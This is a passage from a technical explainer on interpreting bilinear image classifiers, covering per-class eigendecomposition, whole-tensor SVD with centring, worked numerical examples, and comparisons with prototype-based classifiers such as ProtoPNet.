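The choice of u matters because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same matrix to all ten class matrices would leave every prediction unchanged but would generally change the eigenvectors of every class. The eigenvectors for a single class can therefore include patterns that raise all ten logits equally and don't affect the decision.

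Subtracting the matrix of a rival class, or the average matrix of several, from a class's own matrix removes what the classes have in common. Pearce and colleagues point out in their plain-language account that the result is still symmetric, so the same procedure works. But the difference needs a new decomposition, because its eigenvectors are not a mixture of the two classes' lists.

Pearce and colleagues found this problem in a small language model in their workshop paper. Several eigenvectors for the output "swim" responded to grammar that would suit almost any verb. After they subtracted the average of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", the eigenvectors responded to more specific contexts, including sentences about aquatic animals, but the strongest positive one still responded partly to the phrase "love to".

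Each decomposition for the digits and clothes used a single class's interaction matrix, so the resulting pictures show what raises or lowers that class's logit. This is not quite the same as what makes the classifier choose that class over another.

### A worked example with three pixels

Suppose an image has three pixels and a classifier has three hidden units, which compute x₁(2x₁ + 2x₂), 2x₂² and x₃². The classifier has no embedding, and its output weights for the chosen class are 1, 1 and −1.

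The first unit has the templates w = (1, 0, 0) and v = (2, 2, 0), so its matrix wvᵀ has 2, 2, 0 in the top row and zeros below. The second contributes a 2 in the middle of the diagonal and the third a −1 at the end. The sum is

M = [[2, 2, 0], [0, 2, 0], [0, 0, −1]],

and symmetrising it splits the off-diagonal 2 evenly between its two positions:

Q = [[2, 1, 0], [1, 2, 0], [0, 0, −1]].

The eigenvectors are (1, 1, 0)/√2 with eigenvalue 3, (1, −1, 0)/√2 with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 0, 1) with eigenvalue −1. To check the first, multiply Q by (1, 1, 0), which gives (3, 3, 0). (Passing M to `eigh` without symmetrising it would have given eigenvalues of 2, 2 and −1, because the lower triangle of M contains only the diagonal.)

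The table scores three images both ways, first with the hidden units and then with the eigenvectors.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3, times −1 | Logit | λ = 3 | λ = 1 | λ = −1 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the image's inner product with the top eigenvector is 1/√2. Its square is ½, and multiplying by 3 gives 1.5. The second eigenvector contributes the remaining 0.5. Keeping only the top eigenvector would give 1.5 instead of 2 for this image and 6 instead of 5 for the one above it, but the exact logit for (1, 1, 0).

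The top eigenvector contributes 1.5(x₁ + x₂)², and no hidden unit computes a similar function. One of the first unit's templates points in the same direction as the eigenvector, but the unit multiplies that template's response by x₁ instead of squaring it. On the image (0, 1, 0), the first unit therefore outputs zero, while the top eigenvector contributes 1.5.

Someone inspecting the units one at a time would also see some evidence against the class that is absent from the whole class matrix. The first unit alone has eigenvalues of about 2.41 and −0.41, but the second unit more than cancels the negative one. The only negative direction in the whole class matrix is the third pixel.

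### What is special about the eigenvectors

A logit can be written in forms other than a sum of squares, and even as a sum of squares it can be written with vectors other than the eigenvectors. In the three-pixel example, replacing the first two terms with 2(x₁ + ½x₂)² + 1.5x₂² leaves the score of every image unchanged. Berkes and Wiskott (2006) state the general rule in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*. Once each eigenvector is multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value, the vectors with positive eigenvalues can be rotated among themselves, and so can those with negative eigenvalues, without changing the output.

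Berkes and Wiskott studied models of neurons in the visual cortex, which can also be quadratic functions of an image. Their work gives a reason for choosing the eigenvectors. Among all images of length one, the first eigenvector produces the highest output, which equals its eigenvalue. (Their formula has an extra factor of ½.) The second eigenvector produces the highest output among images of length one at right angles to the first, and so on down to the last, which produces the lowest output of all. In the example, no image of length one produces an output above 3 or below −1.

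The eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues also give the closest approximation to Q for any fixed number of directions, measured by the sum of squared errors in its entries. They are therefore a natural summary of Q, although a small error in these entries does not guarantee a small error on real images.

The documentation of *Bilinear* also turns a bilinear layer into squares, by applying the identity ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)² to each hidden unit. This works for all outputs at once, but it doubles the number of hidden units and does not rank them. A layer with 512 units becomes 1,024 squares, compared with at most 512 for one class's eigendecomposition. (The printed code scales the output weights by ½ where the identity requires ¼, so it doubles every logit.)

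### How to read an eigenvector plot

Two signs are easy to confuse when reading a plot of an eigenvector. The colours show the signs of the pixel values in v, while the sign of the eigenvalue determines whether the eigenvector counts for or against the class.

Pixel brightness is never negative in MNIST, so an image's inner product with an eigenvector picture can be split into two parts. Let b be the amount the image gains from the blue region and r the amount it loses from the red region, both counted as positive numbers. The eigenvector then contributes

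λ(b − r)² = λ(b² + r² − 2br).

Some values for λ = 2 and λ = −2:

| Ink in the image | b | r | Contribution if λ = 2 | Contribution if λ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on blue | 3 | 0 | 18 | −18 |
| Only on red | 0 | 3 | 18 | −18 |
| Equally on both | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly on blue | 3 | 1 | 8 | −8 |

With a positive eigenvector, red ink alone raises the class score as much as blue ink alone, and only the term −2br, for ink on both, lowers it. Red therefore does not mean "ink here counts against the class", as it would in the template of a linear classifier. In terms of pixel pairs, a positive eigenvector raises the score for two lit pixels in regions of the same colour and lowers it for two lit pixels in regions of different colours. A negative eigenvector does the reverse.

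One picture can contain two separate patterns, one in each colour. For the digit 1, for example, these can be strokes with different slants.

Which region the software colours blue is arbitrary. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues chose the sign that made the blue region similar to the images with the strongest response. That makes the pictures easier to recognise but requires running the model on data. An alternative that needs only the weights is flipping the sign of any picture whose pixel values have a negative sum.

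It also helps to check the colour scale. If the software scales each picture to the full range of colours, a weak eigenvector looks as vivid as a strong one, and only the eigenvalue printed beside it shows the difference. The eigenvalues also need careful interpretation, because they rank directions in the model's internal space, where the embedding may have stretched some patterns more than others.

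### What the digit spectra contain

Each digit's matrix in the ICLR model has 512 eigenvalues, but Pearce and colleagues found that only a small fraction are more than negligible. Their plots show only the 20 most positive and the 20 most negative. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* found that the first few eigenvectors also dominate for the digits 5 to 9 in networks with nearly bilinear layers.

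For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions. The next two respond to the bottom part of the digit. The strongest negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but they mostly correspond to signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right where a 5 would have its horizontal stroke.

The first positive eigenvector for 2 matches the bottom of the digit, and the second positive eigenvector for 6 matches the whole shape. The first negative eigenvector for 4 is a pattern that would most likely make the digit a 9, presumably the stroke that closes the top of the 4.

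A negative eigenvector like that one is useful because a 9 contains most of the strokes of a 4. The positive eigenvectors for 4 therefore give a 9 a high score, and the negative eigenvector can lower that score. But a negative eigenvector can also be a by-product of how the hidden units are built. A reader can test a suspected role by checking whether the eigenvector makes large contributions on images of the confusable digit.

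These descriptions come from looking at the pictures, and Pearce and colleagues present them as a qualitative assessment. Nobody has reported an experiment in which people described or matched the eigenvectors without knowing the class. A description like "top stroke of a 5" is convincing partly because the viewer already knows the picture belongs to 5.

### Why one stroke can take two eigenvectors

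A pair of eigenvectors like the two for the top stroke of 5 can do something that a single one cannot, even though the two look redundant. Berkes and Wiskott found such pairs in a model trained on patches of natural images. In one of its units, the two largest eigenvalues were 6.56 and 6.54. Their eigenvectors were both small patches of stripes (Gabor wavelets) with the same orientation and spacing, but the stripes in one were shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

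Suppose that an image contains the same stripes at an arbitrary position, which is described by an angle θ. Its overlap with the first eigenvector is proportional to cos θ and its overlap with the second to sin θ. If both eigenvalues equal λ, the two contributions add up to a multiple of

λ cos²θ + λ sin²θ = λ,

which does not depend on θ. The pair responds equally strongly wherever the stripes fall.

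Pearce and colleagues compare the two eigenvectors for the top stroke of a 5 to Gabor filters, so this pair may work similarly and tolerate strokes at slightly different heights. But they did not test this by moving the stroke and measuring the pair's combined response.

Interpreting the two pictures together is also safer when their eigenvalues are this close, because a small change in the weights could replace each picture with a mixture of both.

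Eigenvectors further down the list are generally harder to read as pictures, but they may still be important. Berkes and Wiskott could interpret the first two and last two eigenvectors of the units they examined, but found the others difficult to interpret directly, even though some had large eigenvalues. In one unit, the third and fourth eigenvalues were 4.72 and 4.64, about 70% of the first.

### Why so few eigenvalues are large

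The lists are short partly because weight decay shrinks the long tail of weak eigenvalues, and perhaps also because of the order in which training learns the directions. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* analyses an idealised case in which very small gradient steps fit a product of two weight matrices to a fixed target matrix. If the weights start small and aligned with the target's singular directions, each direction grows towards its target strength s independently of the others.

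If the two factors also contribute equally to each direction, the equation for its current strength c simplifies to

dc/dt = 2c(s − c).

Strong directions therefore grow first. Starting from c = 0.01, a direction with a target strength of 3 reaches half its target about 2.4 times as fast as one with a target strength of 1. Stopping training early would leave the weakest directions close to zero.

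A real digit classifier learns from labels through a classification loss, so it has no fixed target matrix. Its noisy training and third set of weights, P, also make the analysis harder to apply. The analysis makes it plausible that only a few directions are strong, but it does not predict how many to expect for MNIST.

### Edges in clothing images

The top eigenvectors of the Fashion-MNIST models look less like whole objects. Pearce and colleagues describe them as edge detectors for specific parts of a garment, such as the gap between trouser legs. In the workshop paper, they also mention the neck and sleeve areas of shirts, pullovers and coats.

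The squared overlap lets an eigenvector detect an edge. Suppose a row of three pixels across the thighs covers the left leg, the gap and the right leg, and an eigenvector (1, −2, 1)/√6 has an eigenvalue of 1. Trousers fill the outer two pixels, so the image is (1, 0, 1) and the contribution is (2/√6)² = ⅔. A dress fills all three, so the image is (1, 1, 1), the positive and negative terms cancel, and the contribution is zero. The eigenvector therefore responds to contrast between neighbouring pixels but not to the brightness they share.

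Because of the square, a narrow strip that fills only the gap, (0, 1, 0), also gets ⅔. This does little harm on a dataset with hardly any garments of that shape, but "gap between trouser legs" describes how the direction responds to clothes, not to every possible image.

Digits and clothes probably lead to different eigenvectors because digits overlap with each other less than many clothes do. Digits are thin strokes on a black background, and different digits have strokes in different places. Pullovers, coats and shirts all fill much the same area in the middle of the image, so brightness there does little to distinguish them, and most of the useful evidence is along the outline.

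### Explaining a single prediction

The same decomposition can explain why the classifier gave a particular image its label. Each eigenvector contributes λ(v·Ex)² to its class's logit, and sorting these contributions shows which eigenvectors mattered most. In a single-layer model without biases, the contributions for a class sum exactly to its logit. There are 5,120 contributions across the ten digits, most of them tiny.

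Pearce and colleagues analyzed two MNIST test images in this way. One was a badly drawn 5 that the model classified correctly. The image somewhat resembled a 5, a 6 and an 8, and the positive eigenvectors supported all three about equally. The model chose 5 because the negative eigenvectors lowered the logit for 5 by far the least.

The other was a 2 that the model classified as a 7. Its top stroke was fairly flat and its diagonal fairly steep, so it matched the top eigenvector for 7 better than the eigenvectors for 2, which respond to more curved and slanted strokes. The negative eigenvectors made little difference here.

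Dooms and colleagues did something similar for a photograph of a house number 3 that looked almost like a 9. Their model had three bilinear layers, and they traced its features back to the pixels by treating the early layers as linear, which makes the analysis less exact. The feature with the largest positive effect belonged to the digit 9, so someone who looked only at that feature would have predicted the wrong digit. A long tail of negative features reduced the logit for 9 until 3 came out slightly ahead.

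Three images are too few to show how often weak or negative directions decide the outcome. These directions are also likely to matter most on ambiguous images, where the leading logits are close and small contributions can change their order. On a clearly written digit, the top positive eigenvectors may well be enough.

### Ranking by eigenvalue or by activation

An eigenvalue measures how strongly the classifier would respond to an image that matched the eigenvector exactly, but no digit does. Most of the eigenvectors contain negative values, which MNIST pixels cannot have, and even the blue region alone may look unlike anything in the dataset. Berkes and Wiskott warn that, in their own setting, the ideal input can be artificial and other inputs may account for more of what the function does in practice.

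The alternative is to rank eigenvectors by their mean activation, the average of λ(v·Ex)² over a set of images. The two rankings differ in the three-pixel example. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and −1 tie in absolute size, but their mean activations over the three images in the table are 0.17 and −0.33, so the second has twice the effect. The top eigenvector has a mean activation of 4.5 and ranks first either way.

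On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Pearce and colleagues found that ranking the positive eigenvectors by mean activation instead of eigenvalue puts pictures of more complete digits or garments higher. A picture of a whole digit overlaps with more of the ink in a typical image than a picture of one stroke does, so its mean activation can be higher even if its eigenvalue is smaller. The two rankings often differ only slightly, since the eigenvector with the highest mean activation frequently has the largest or second-largest eigenvalue.

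The choice of ranking affects the impression a figure gives. The workshop paper's main figure ranks by mean activation, and many of its digits look nearly complete. A reader who compares it with a figure sorted by eigenvalue could conclude that the two models had learned different things when only the sorting differed.

Mean activation also depends on the images used for the average, so using it gives up some of the advantage of analyzing weights without data. An eigenvector that added 4 to the logit for 5 on every image would rank near the top, but this constant would not help distinguish a 5 from a 3. To find the eigenvectors that separate two digits, it is better to compare each eigenvector's average contributions on images of the two digits, or to decompose the difference between the two class matrices.

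## Finding directions shared by all classes: singular value decomposition of the whole tensor

Decomposing a digit classifier one class at a time gives ten overlapping lists of eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues point out that the eigenvectors are orthogonal only within a class, so a vertical stroke that counts towards 1, 4 and 7 can appear in three lists, in a slightly different form each time. Singular value decomposition (SVD) of the whole bilinear tensor finds such shared patterns directly. It also finds the output directions, which the analyst has to choose in the per-class method.

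### Flattening the tensor

Writing out each class's interaction matrix as one long row and stacking the ten rows gives a table with 614,656 columns. An ordinary SVD then writes the table as a sum of at most ten terms,

B = σ₁ u₁ ⊗ q₁ + σ₂ u₂ ⊗ q₂ + …,

where u ⊗ q is the table whose rows are copies of q, each multiplied by one entry of u. The vector u has one number per class and describes how the classes share the term. The singular value σ is the term's strength. The long row q folds back into a 784 × 784 matrix whose squared entries sum to one. The logit of class c is

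σ₁ u₁(c) · xᵀq₁x + σ₂ u₂(c) · xᵀq₂x + …

Each quadratic form xᵀqx is a single number shared by all ten classes. Only the size and sign of its weight differ between classes.

The matrix q is a weighted sum of the class matrices, q = (1/σ) Σ_c u(c)Q_c. In other words, it is the interaction matrix of the output direction u, rescaled. It is symmetric because the class matrices are, so it has eigenvectors that can be drawn as images in the usual way. An eigenvector v of q with eigenvalue λ adds

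σ u(c) λ (v·x)²

to the logit of class c. A positive eigenvalue therefore counts in favour of the classes with positive entries in u and against those with negative entries. A negative eigenvalue does the reverse. Flipping the signs of u and q together changes nothing, so the sign of an eigenvalue has no meaning until it is read alongside u.

The class matrices must be symmetric before flattening. Suppose two classes both compute x₁x₂, one with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) and the other with the two templates swapped. Their raw matrices have a 1 in different corners, so the SVD gives two unrelated terms of equal strength. After symmetrising, the two rows are identical and the SVD correctly gives a single shared term.

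### An example with two classes

Take an image of two pixels and two classes with the matrices

Q₁ = diag(2, −1) and Q₂ = diag(−1, 2),

where diag lists the diagonal entries and the rest are zero. The logits are 2x₁² − x₂² and 2x₂² − x₁². The flattened rows are (2, 0, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 0, 2). Each row has a squared length of 5, and their inner product is −4. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the table of inner products,

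[[5, −4], [−4, 5]],

which are 9 and 1. The singular values are therefore 3 and 1.

The first term has u = (1, −1)/√2 and q = diag(1, −1)/√2. It adds 1.5(x₁² − x₂²) to the first logit and subtracts the same amount from the second. This term accounts for 90% of the squared norm (9 out of 10). The second term has u = (1, 1)/√2 and q = diag(1, 1)/√2, and adds 0.5(x₁² + x₂²) to both logits.

| Image | First term, class 1 | First term, class 2 | Second term, both classes | Logits |
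|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2, −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| (0.5, 1) | −1.125 | 1.125 | 0.625 | −0.5, 1.75 |

The first singular term shows that the two pixels matter equally in the choice between the classes. The eigenvectors of class 1 are the two pixels, with eigenvalues 2 and −1, which on their own would suggest that the first pixel matters twice as much as the second.

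### Subtracting what all classes have in common

The second term adds the same amount to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so this term never affects the decision. Here the SVD put the common part in a separate term and ranked it last, but neither is guaranteed.

Adding 2(x₁² + x₂²) to both logits changes the matrices to diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4), and the tensor's singular values become 5 and 3. The common term ranks first, with 25/34 or 74% of the squared norm, and the term that determines every classification ranks second. Adding x₁² to both logits of the original example instead gives diag(3, −1) and diag(0, 2), and the first class vector becomes about (0.96, −0.29). The first term now appears to concern mainly class 1, although the classifier still makes the same predictions.

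Subtracting the average class matrix from each class matrix before the SVD fixes this problem. In the original example, the average is diag(½, ½), which leaves diag(1.5, −1.5) and diag(−1.5, 1.5). The singular values are 3 and 0. Both altered versions give the same result because they have the same differences between classes. The image (1, 0) now has logits of 1.5 and −1.5 instead of 2 and −1, but the first class still gets a probability of about 95%.

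After centring, the entries of u sum to zero in every term with a nonzero singular value. Each such term is therefore a contrast that raises some classes and lowers others, and with ten classes there are at most nine of these terms. Subtracting one class's matrix instead of the average would also preserve the probabilities, but the directions would then depend on which class was chosen. The squared norm of the centred tensor is proportional to the sum of squared distances between all pairs of class matrices, so the SVD ranks contrasts by how much they contribute to that sum.

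Centring takes one line of code, because subtracting the average row from the output weights P has the same effect. Language-model researchers also centre the weights that produce a score, or logit, for each word. The documentation of TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer*, software for inspecting such models, recommends this because components that add something to every logit can otherwise be misleading.

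### Computing it without the large table

The full table is unnecessary. As in the example, the class vectors are eigenvectors of the small table of inner products between class matrices, which the weights give directly. For hidden units k and l, the inner product of their symmetric matrices is

½[(wₖ·wₗ)(vₖ·vₗ) + (wₖ·vₗ)(vₖ·wₗ)].

With the same weight names as in the per-class code, the calculation is:

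```
Pc = P - P.mean(0)                     # centre over the classes
A, B = W @ E, V @ E                    # templates in pixel space
H = ((A @ A.T) * (B @ B.T) + (A @ B.T) * (B @ A.T)) / 2
vals, U = eigh(Pc @ H @ Pc.T)          # a 10 x 10 matrix
u, s = U[:, -1], vals[-1] ** 0.5       # strongest contrast
M = A.T @ ((u @ Pc)[:, None] * B) / s
q = (M + M.T) / 2
lam, vecs = eigh(q)                    # pictures for this contrast
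```

Squaring loses some numerical precision, but this affects only the weakest terms.

The second line merges the embedding E into the templates, which puts them in pixel space. This matters more here than in the per-class method, because the singular values would otherwise depend on the model's internal coordinates, which are partly arbitrary. Stretching one internal direction in E and shrinking it to match in W and V leaves every logit unchanged, but it changes the norms of the internal matrices and can therefore reorder their singular values.

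### The full higher-order SVD

Flattening treats the pixel pairs as one long axis. *A Multilinear Singular Value Decomposition* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, 2000) defined a version of the singular value decomposition that finds directions along every axis of a tensor. The underlying model came from psychometrics, where Tucker had used it for data such as many people's scores on many traits, measured by several methods.

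Their procedure arranges the tensor as a table with one axis as its rows, runs an SVD, and repeats this for each axis. For a bilinear classifier, the SVD along the class axis is the same as the flattened SVD above. The SVD along a pixel axis uses a table with 784 rows and 7,840 columns, and its singular directions are images. Both pixel axes give the same images because the class matrices are symmetric.

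If a₁, a₂ and so on are these images, the logit of class c becomes

Σ sᵢⱼₖ uᵢ(c)(aⱼ·x)(aₖ·x),

summed over all i, j and k. The numbers sᵢⱼₖ form the core tensor. In the SVD of a matrix the corresponding core is diagonal, so each direction on one side pairs with a single direction on the other. De Lathauwer and colleagues showed by counting free parameters that this is generally impossible for a three-way tensor. Most entries of the core can be nonzero, so every image can interact with every other. The eigenvectors of a single q have no such cross terms and are much easier to read.

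The shared images also don't show whether evidence counts for or against a class. They are the eigenvectors of Σ_c Q_c², and squaring a matrix makes all its eigenvalues non-negative. In the two-class example, Q₁² + Q₂² is diag(5, 5), which has no preferred direction, even though the classifier treats the two pixels in opposite ways. The shared images are more useful for compression, because a direction with a singular value near zero hardly affects any class.

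Truncating an ordinary SVD gives the closest approximation for its rank, but De Lathauwer and colleagues found that discarding a tensor's weakest directions on several axes at once generally does not. The difference was small in a 3 × 3 × 3 example, where truncation gave an error of 1.0880 and the best tensor with the same rank limits had an error of 1.0848. Truncating only the class axis avoids this problem because, as Tarasov and colleagues note, this case (which they call Tucker-1) reduces to a truncated SVD.

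They also caution that the factors of a general Tucker model are not directly interpretable, because mixing the directions on an axis can be undone in the core without changing the tensor. Higher-order SVD removes most of this freedom by requiring orthogonality and a particular ordering. These requirements are conventions, and the flattened SVD depends on them too. A different set of non-orthogonal class contrasts could describe the same logits exactly.

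### Strokes that several digits share

Pearce and colleagues applied the flattened SVD to their MNIST model in Appendix D of the ICLR paper. The strongest output direction contrasts 1, 4 and 7, which all have a clear vertical stroke, with digits where a horizontal stroke stands out, mainly 5. The second makes a similar distinction, but mostly in the top half of the image, based on whether the top stroke starts or ends on the left or the right.

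Neither pattern is easy to see in the ten separate lists. The eigenvectors for 5 include its top stroke, but they do not show that the same stroke counts against 1, 4 and 7, or that this is the strongest contrast in the weights.

A single digit, such as 5 or 6, dominates some of the remaining directions. Weaker directions often pick out parts of digits that look meaningful but are hard to describe. Pearce and colleagues concluded that for MNIST the results were not much easier to interpret than the class-by-class ones. They expected the method to become more useful, but also to need more computation, as the number of classes grows.

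The dominance of single digits has at least two possible explanations. The matrix for 5 may be larger than the others and so contribute more to the squared norm. The weights may also not have been centred, since the appendix does not mention centring. Without it, a pattern common to all ten digits can tilt a contrast towards one class, as adding x₁² did in the two-class example. Repeating the analysis with centred weights would show how much of the effect remains.

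The later directions are probably hard to name partly because of the method. Each class vector must be at right angles to all the earlier ones, so each term leaves fewer options for the next. For ten centred classes, the first eight vectors determine the ninth except for its sign. If two distinctions the classifier has learned overlap, as "has a vertical line" and "has a closed loop" might, at most one of them can appear unmixed.

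The evidence is also thin, because it comes from two well-described directions in one model, and the people who named them were looking at both the pictures and the digits' contributions. The appendix does not report whether another training run would give the same contrasts in the same order.

### What the singular values rank

A singular value σ measures the size of a contrast in the weights. If every pixel is an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance one, the quadratic form σxᵀqx has variance 2σ². The SVD therefore also ranks contrasts by how much their contribution to the classifier's output varies on images of random noise.

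Digit images are not random noise, so two contrasts with the same singular value can have very different effects on a test set. This happens, for example, if one depends on strokes and the other on pairs of border pixels that are almost always black. Training with input noise suppresses the second kind, but a contrast's singular value and its effect on the test set can still differ.

Even for static, the ranking depends on what is measured. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues stress that the choice of metric determines which directions in weight space count. They compare models by the average product of their outputs on Gaussian inputs. For two quadratic forms with matrices A and B, this average is

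2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B).

The first part is twice the plain inner product of the weights. The second part depends on the traces, which are the average outputs on static. In the uncentred two-class example, this measure changes the squared strengths from 9 and 1 to 18 and 4, so the first term's share falls from 90% to 82%.

The effect can be much larger with more pixels. For a 784-pixel image, a contrast in total squared brightness has the matrix I/28, where I is the identity matrix and dividing by 28 gives unit norm. Its trace is 28, so its squared strength is 2 + 784 = 786, compared with 2 for a unit-norm contrast with zero trace. The Gaussian average would therefore rank the brightness contrast far ahead, whereas the plain SVD would rank the two equally. A brightness contrast is plausible in a digit classifier because a 1 usually has much less ink than a 0.

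Neither measure ranks contrasts by their effect on accuracy. Suppose one contrast separates 0 from 1 by ten logits on typical images, and a weaker one separates 4 from 9 by one logit. Halving the first would change few labels, but halving the second could change many. A high singular value means that the classifier's weights contain a strong contrast, but its decisions may not depend on that contrast. Pearce and colleagues did not measure accuracy after removing the shared directions.

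If images are available, an easy alternative is to run the classifier on them, centre the ten logits of each image, subtract each class's average over the images, and take the SVD of the resulting table. This ranks class contrasts by how much they vary on real inputs. It still does not measure accuracy, and it loses the independence from data that makes weight analysis attractive. A large disagreement between this ranking and the one from the weights would suggest that real images rarely produce some of the contrasts that are strong in the weights.

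### Choosing between the two methods

The per-class method is usually the better starting point for a classifier with a few named classes. Pearce and colleagues prefer it in their workshop paper because the analyst can choose output directions that already mean something, such as a particular digit. The shared directions would spread the answer to a question about one class or one pair of classes over several terms.

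With only two classes, the SVD adds no information, because centring leaves a single contrast, the difference between the two class matrices. Pearce and colleagues decomposed that difference directly in a task with the labels True and False.

The flattened SVD is more useful when there are too many classes to inspect one at a time. A model with 1,000 classes would produce 1,000 lists of eigenvectors, many of which would probably show the same edges and strokes. If the singular values fall quickly, a few dozen shared matrices could replace most of the lists. The full table for 28 × 28 images would have about 615 million entries, but the SVD can be computed from the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of inner products between the class matrices. The flattened SVD also suits layers whose outputs have no labels, where there is no obvious direction to start from.

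The methods also work well in sequence. An analyst can use the SVD to find a contrast, such as vertical against horizontal digits, whose class vector has awkward weights on all ten classes. The analyst can then replace it with a simpler contrast, such as the average of 1, 4 and 7 minus 5, and decompose the corresponding matrix. This matrix has a slightly smaller norm relative to the length of its class vector, but its eigenvectors describe a contrast that can be stated in words.

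## Comparing the directions with prototype templates

Some of the strongest eigenvectors of a digit classifier look like a digit. In the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues write that a top eigenvector either emphasises a curve segment or "resembles a prototypical class image". Such a resemblance can have several causes, so it is not enough to show that the classifier stores a typical 3, for example, and compares every image with it. A classifier that does compare images with stored examples has weights of a recognisable form.

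### Four kinds of reference image

The simplest reference image is the class mean, the pixel-by-pixel average of all training images of a class. A classifier can pick the class whose mean m is closest to the image x, which gives each class the score −|x − m|². Eldén (2007), in *Classification of Handwritten Digits*, tried this on 16×16 digits from the US Postal Service and got about 75% of the test digits right. Eldén thinks the method does poorly because it ignores how much the images within a class vary.

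A linear classifier scores an input x as w·x plus a constant. The weights w are trained to separate the classes, so they need not look like a typical member of a class. For example, a pixel that is bright in every class is also bright in every class mean, but it does little to separate the classes.

Eldén also tested a method that does use the variation within a class. It puts all training images of one digit side by side as the columns of a matrix and computes the matrix's SVD, which gives a ranked list of "singular images". For the digit 3, the first one looks very much like the mean of the 3s, and the next few show the main ways in which 3s vary. To classify an image x, the method measures how much of it the first k singular images of each class fail to reproduce. The squared length of this remainder is

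|x|² − (u₁·x)² − … − (uₖ·x)².

The term |x|² is the same for every class, so the smallest remainder belongs to the class with the largest sum of squared overlaps. The method is therefore a bilinear classifier without biases, in which each class matrix has the eigenvectors u₁ to uₖ, all with eigenvalue 1. Accuracy was 80% with one singular image per class, 90% with four and 93% with ten. These tests used more training digits than the test of the class means, so the extra data may explain part of the rise from 75% to 80%.

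Savas and Eldén (2006) extended the approach to tensors in *Handwritten digit classification using higher order singular value decomposition*. Their method decomposes training images, whereas the higher-order SVD of a bilinear tensor decomposes trained weights.

A network can also learn its prototypes. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7×7 grid of feature vectors. For each learned prototype, ProtoPNet finds the smallest squared distance, D, to any of these vectors and converts it into a similarity, log((D + 1)/(D + ε)), where ε is a small constant. A weighted sum of the similarities gives the logit for each species. For one clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.95 to a prototype of its own species'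 head and 1.45 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

Training also replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the same class, so a real picture can illustrate every prototype. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, reports that people consider them interpretable because the final layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent real parts of the data. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) gives an example in which the model classifies an image as a 2 mainly because part of it resembles the 2 in training image 8613. Training a bilinear classifier doesn't tie its eigenvectors to examples in this way.

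| Reference image | Where it comes from | How it enters the class score |
|---|---|---|
| Class mean m | Average of the class's images | Minus the squared distance from x to m |
| Linear weights w | Training to separate the classes | w·x plus a constant |
| First singular image u | SVD of the class's images | (u·x)² |
| ProtoPNet prototype | Training, then the nearest real patch | Weighted similarity to the closest patch of x |
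| Eigenvector v | Decomposition of trained weights | λ(v·x)² |

Pearce and colleagues cite ProtoPNet as an example of constraining a model to use understandable parts. They say this approach typically requires labelled concepts and reduces accuracy somewhat. However, ProtoPNet needs only a label for each whole image, and Chen and colleagues report that its accuracy is comparable to that of similar networks without prototypes.

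### What a prototype classifier looks like in bilinear form

Suppose a classifier scores each class by the distance from the image to a template t. Multiplying out the square gives

−|x − t|² = −x·x + 2t·x − t·t.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, point out that the first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. The other two terms form a linear classifier with weights 2t and constant −t·t.

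The template classifier, written as a bilinear classifier with biases, has the same quadratic matrix for every class, Q = −I, where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting the average class matrix therefore leaves zero. Every direction is an eigenvector of −I with eigenvalue −1, so the eigenvectors contain no information about the template, which is entirely in the linear term.

The template does appear if the analyst appends a constant 1 to the image and decomposes the larger matrix

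Q′ = [[−I, t], [tᵀ, −t·t]].

The strongest eigenvector of Q′ has eigenvalue −(1 + |t|²), and its pixel part is a multiple of t. It contributes −(t·x/|t| − |t|)² to the score, which is zero when the image's overlap with the template, t·x, equals |t|² and negative otherwise. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue can therefore show the class's own prototype rather than a pattern that counts against the class.

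Most of Pearce and colleagues' models have no biases and so no linear term. Such a model can still imitate a template, for example by using a diagonal matrix with entries 2t₁, 2t₂ and so on in place of the linear term 2t·x. This works on purely black-and-white images, where every pixel is 0 or 1. If the entries are all different, the matrix's eigenvectors are single pixels, and the template is visible only in the list of eigenvalues. The top eigenvectors of the trained digit models cover hundreds of pixels, so these models don't mainly work this way.

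The other way uses the matrix Q = ttᵀ, which gives the score (t·x)². Here t is the top eigenvector, up to length, but ink outside the template doesn't affect the score. With t = (1, 1, 0, 0), the images (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both score 4, although the distance score is 0 for the first and −2 for the second. To penalise the extra ink, a matrix needs other eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues.

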